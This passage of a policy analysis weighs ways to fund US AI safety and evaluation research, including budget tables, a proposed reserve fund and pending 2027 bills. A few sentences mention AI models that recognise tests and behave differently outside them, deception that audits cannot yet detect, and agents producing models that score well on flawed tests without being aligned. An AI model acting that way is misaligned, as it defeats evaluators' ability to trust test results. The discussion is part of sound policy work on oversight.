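In February 2026, the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that it expected to open a second round of the fund that summer. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it plans other academic grants. Having more than a dozen backers did not guarantee the fund a second round, and a researcher who hires a doctoral student for four years can't rely on a fund that may open only once.

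The closest American example is the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023. It has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. A federal version would probably need a law letting agencies combine their appropriations.

### A new agency

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, proposed a more ambitious solution in its *Final Report* (2021). It wanted a National Technology Foundation that would work alongside NSF, take larger risks and turn research into useful technology more quickly. It also wanted the government to double its spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The President requested about $2.8 billion for all AI research that year, less than a tenth of the proposed amount.

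Congress never created the foundation, so it has no track record. Instead, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized a new technology directorate inside NSF. The act also authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. Similarly, Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 but provided no money for it until 2009.

A new agency would have to hire experts, write rules and find an office while companies released several generations of AI models. It might spend its first budget on programs that Congress had transferred from elsewhere. Relabeling those programs would then be its quickest way to appear productive.

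Congress could create an AI safety agency to protect people, which would give its officials a reason to ask questions that might embarrass the industry. The other structures can't offer this advantage. EPA and NIOSH spent nearly all of their nanotechnology money on safety because they existed to protect people. The proposed National Technology Foundation would not have had the same advantage, because its main purpose was to help the United States compete in technology.

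### Scoring the six structures

In the table, each structure scores 2 points on a criterion if its record or design suggests it would largely meet it, 1 if it would partly meet it, and 0 if it probably wouldn't. Others could reasonably score several of these a point higher or lower.

| Structure | Covers unowned questions | Resists relabeling | Independent of promoters | Survives a change of government | Judges proposals well | Total |
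|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited inventory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Set-aside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Lead institute | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Program-manager agency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pooled fund | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| New agency | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The lead institute has the highest total, mainly because its technical experts can judge proposals and because its separate budget is hard to inflate by counting other agencies' old programs. It scores only 1 for survival. The British institute has done well, but its American equivalent survived a change of President only with a new name and a narrower mandate, and Congress still has not authorized it, as FedScoop reported.

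The program-manager agency scores 1 for judging proposals because the quality of its decisions depends so much on one person. A good manager may recognize an idea that a committee would reject, but one who is wrong about the direction of AI can misdirect a whole program.

The totals weight every criterion equally, which is hard to defend. A study that follows several generations of models needs a funder that will still exist in five years, however well that funder judges proposals. The set-aside has the lowest total even though it is the only structure with full marks for survival.

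Congress could reduce the weaknesses of the two structures that best cover questions no agency is responsible for. It could set aside by law a fixed share of AI research money for a fund devoted to those questions, and have the Government Accountability Office inventory what the fund and the agencies pay for. This would not require a new agency, but someone would have to run the fund.

### The case for keeping several funders

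The simplest option is to keep the current system and give the agencies more money. An idea that one agency rejects can still win support from another, which is the main advantage of having several funders. A President who dislikes one line of research would also have to act against several agencies to stop it.

Concentrating public funding in a central institute can shut out a whole line of research, even when the institute does good work. If the head of a single national fund believed interpretability was a dead end, the fund could reject every interpretability project for several years without breaking a rule, and nobody would learn what those projects might have found.

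Britain has several AI safety funders, but they overlap. The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, and ARIA is one of its backers. When that project didn't reopen, ARIA was looking for teams to verify secure software. A mathematician with a new theory of what determines an AI system's goals might not have found suitable funding from either.

Giving each US agency more money would help with questions that agencies already want to study. It would do much less for research on interactions between many companies' AI agents, because no agency is clearly responsible for that research.

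The best compromise is to keep the agencies' programs separate and create one reserve that may fund only work they don't. The reserve's managers would have to search the inventory before making an award. Officials at other agencies could also send the reserve good proposals that they could not justify funding themselves.

### Dividing $200 million a year

Suppose Congress provided $200 million a year for AI safety and evaluation research. That would be about 7 percent of the President's 2026 request for all AI research. One possible division is:

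- $50 million for CAISI, as the lead institute;
- $70 million for programs at other agencies, such as NSF, DARPA and the Department of Energy;
- $75 million for a reserve for questions that no agency owns;
- $5 million for an independent audit.

CAISI would have almost twice the $27 million the President requested for 2027. This is still less than the $84 million IFP estimated for a fully equipped center, but the reserve could fund some of the research in that estimate at universities. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 (about $600,000) per project, the reserve could support roughly 125 projects.

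Classifying the projects would take only a small part of the audit budget. If the other $195 million paid for 400 projects and two analysts each spent a day on every project, the task would take 800 working days, or less than a year's work for four full-time analysts. At $250,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost just under $1 million. The remaining $4 million could pay independent teams to repeat about 20 important studies at $200,000 each. This would also help show whether published safety results hold up, a question no general federal program addresses.

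If a fifth of the money at CAISI and the other agencies went to projects that are not mainly about AI safety, the agencies would report $120 million of safety research but do only $96 million. A fifth is close to the share of doubtful projects in both of GAO's nanotechnology audits. If all $200 million had gone through agency programs, the same error would have overstated safety research by $40 million.

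Suppose the auditors find $12 million of the miscounted $24 million, and Congress moves it to the reserve the following year. The table shows how much safety research the money would buy in each case and what would happen if Congress stopped funding CAISI.

| Actual safety research, in millions | As planned | A fifth of agency money miscounted | Auditors find half of it | CAISI loses its funding | CAISI loses its funding and also ran the reserve |
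|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $50 | $40 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Other agencies | $70 | $56 | $56 | $70 | $70 |
| Reserve | $75 | $75 | $87 | $75 | $0 |
| Audit and repeat studies | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| **Total** | **$200** | **$176** | **$188** | **$150** | **$75** |

The audit would recover its full cost if it moved a little more than a fifth of the miscounted money to real safety research, but that would happen only if Congress acted on the findings. Otherwise, the audit would produce a more accurate figure without changing how agencies spend the money.

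These figures assume that the reserve correctly identifies safety research. That is optimistic, since applicants can describe almost any AI work as safety research. If a fifth of the reserve also went to the wrong projects, another $15 million would be lost. However, the reserve's reviewers read every proposal before funding it, a protection that old agency programs lack.

The last two columns show why the lead institute should not control all the funding. Losing CAISI would end a quarter of the research under the planned division. If CAISI also ran the reserve, the loss would be $125 million, or more than three-fifths of the research. Other agencies could not easily take over the projects, because the money would have been in CAISI's appropriation.

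NSF is the most natural home for the reserve because it has a broad mission and experience reviewing university research. But Congress funds NSF and NIST through the same appropriations bill, and the President has proposed deep cuts to both. Congress funds the Department of Energy through a different bill, so placing the reserve there would reduce the risk that it and CAISI both shrink in the same year. The drawback is that the department also leads the Genesis Mission, so officials who promote AI would be close to the reserve.

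Congress could reduce the risk of budget cuts interrupting research by funding multi-year grants in full at the start, whichever agency held the money. A project that already has its full grant can usually continue for a while even if the next appropriation falls.

### Evaluation before alignment

The reserve's managers would also have to choose between research on measuring AI systems and research on making them behave well. The main argument for putting most new public money into evaluation first is that foundations and companies already pay for a good deal of alignment research, but companies have little reason to build tests that everyone can use.

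Better tests also make alignment research more productive, especially when AI agents do the research and use test scores to guide it. If a test is flawed, the agents will quickly and cheaply produce a model that scores well but may not be aligned.

The government also has an advantage in evaluation, because it can see how AI systems perform inside federal agencies and check a model's answers against classified information about weapons. Universities can't do either, though they can study new training methods as well as federal laboratories can.

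Public money would add more if it funded research into which test results predict a model's behavior in ordinary use, rather than additional tests. An agency could spend $75 million testing every new model with methods that the models recognize as tests, and the results might not show how the models behave outside them.

Funders have good reasons not to wait for perfect tests. The AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A new method may take years to develop, so if capabilities keep advancing quickly, funders who wait until the measurement problem is solved may start too late.

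Some alignment research also doesn't require testing current models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the Alignment Project addresses how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Mathematicians can work on parts of both problems now.

A reasonable division of the reserve would be $45 million for evaluation research and $30 million for alignment. At $600,000 each, that would support 75 evaluation projects and 50 alignment projects. The managers should reconsider the division every two years and move money toward alignment as the tests improve or if foundations cut their support.

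### What the White House Accord adds

President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies made voluntary commitments that include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the agreement's terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The President also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

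The accord could increase demand for evaluation research without funding it, because audits require methods. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. No auditor can develop a reliable test for deception in that time. The first audits will probably check whether companies follow their own procedures, which is useful but provides little evidence of how a model behaves when it recognizes a test.

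CAISI or the reserve could make later audits more valuable by using public money to pay for tests that every auditor could use. Companies would then find it harder to shop for the auditor with the easiest tests. The proposed board might recommend such a program, but it is advisory and can't appropriate money, and a voluntary agreement can end whenever the companies or the President lose interest.

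### Bills and budgets for 2027

Current proposals in Congress would mostly strengthen the lead institute.

| Proposal | Amount for CAISI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's 2027 budget request | $27 million for 2027 | Awaiting a full-year spending law |
| House bill to make CAISI permanent | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn by its sponsor |
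| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House bill and offered the amendment. He called $20 million "insufficient" but said nobody could yet know the right amount, Roll Call reported. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported a larger figure. The disagreement was over how much more to provide, which both men left for later.

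Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft Great American AI Act. According to a summary from Trahan's office, it would have CAISI develop voluntary standards, evaluate models and license private organizations to verify companies' safety claims. The Cato Institute notes that CAISI would also carry out independent evaluations.

The $100 million would have to cover all of these duties. That is only $16 million more than IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center, and licensing auditors could use up much of the difference. Managers may also move staff from long-term research to licensing, because licensing has deadlines and applicants who complain about delays. Congress could prevent this by reserving part of the authorization for research grants.

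The draft would also override many state AI laws, which makes its passage less certain. A member of Congress who wants more money for evaluation may still vote against the bill to protect a state's laws. The House committee's separate CAISI bill avoids that conflict but provides only a fifth as much money each year.

The committee's bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent, which passed 29–0, could give alignment researchers more computing power but would not require anyone to study alignment. The Great American AI Act would order a GAO review of how well federal agencies are adopting AI, and Congress could add an audit of safety research to that review at little cost. Neither proposal would create a fund for questions that no agency is responsible for.

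Current bills expire if they have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. In September 2026, before the election, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* found that lawmakers had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

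Research funding may be easier to pass than regulation. The President has asked for a larger CAISI budget, and members of both parties support one. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a lawmaker who was already seeking extra money for the center in the 2027 spending bills. Appropriators could add a small research reserve to the bill that funds the center and direct that it be spent on questions no agency has taken up. The President would have to sign the bill, but it would be unusual to reject one over a few tens of millions of dollars.

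An audit would not need a new law, because committee leaders can ask GAO to examine how agencies spend their money. If they asked in January 2027 and GAO took as long as it did with nanotechnology, its findings would come too late for the 2028 budget. They could get some results sooner by first asking for a list of projects and their costs within a few months, and leaving the harder judgments about each project's purpose for a second report.
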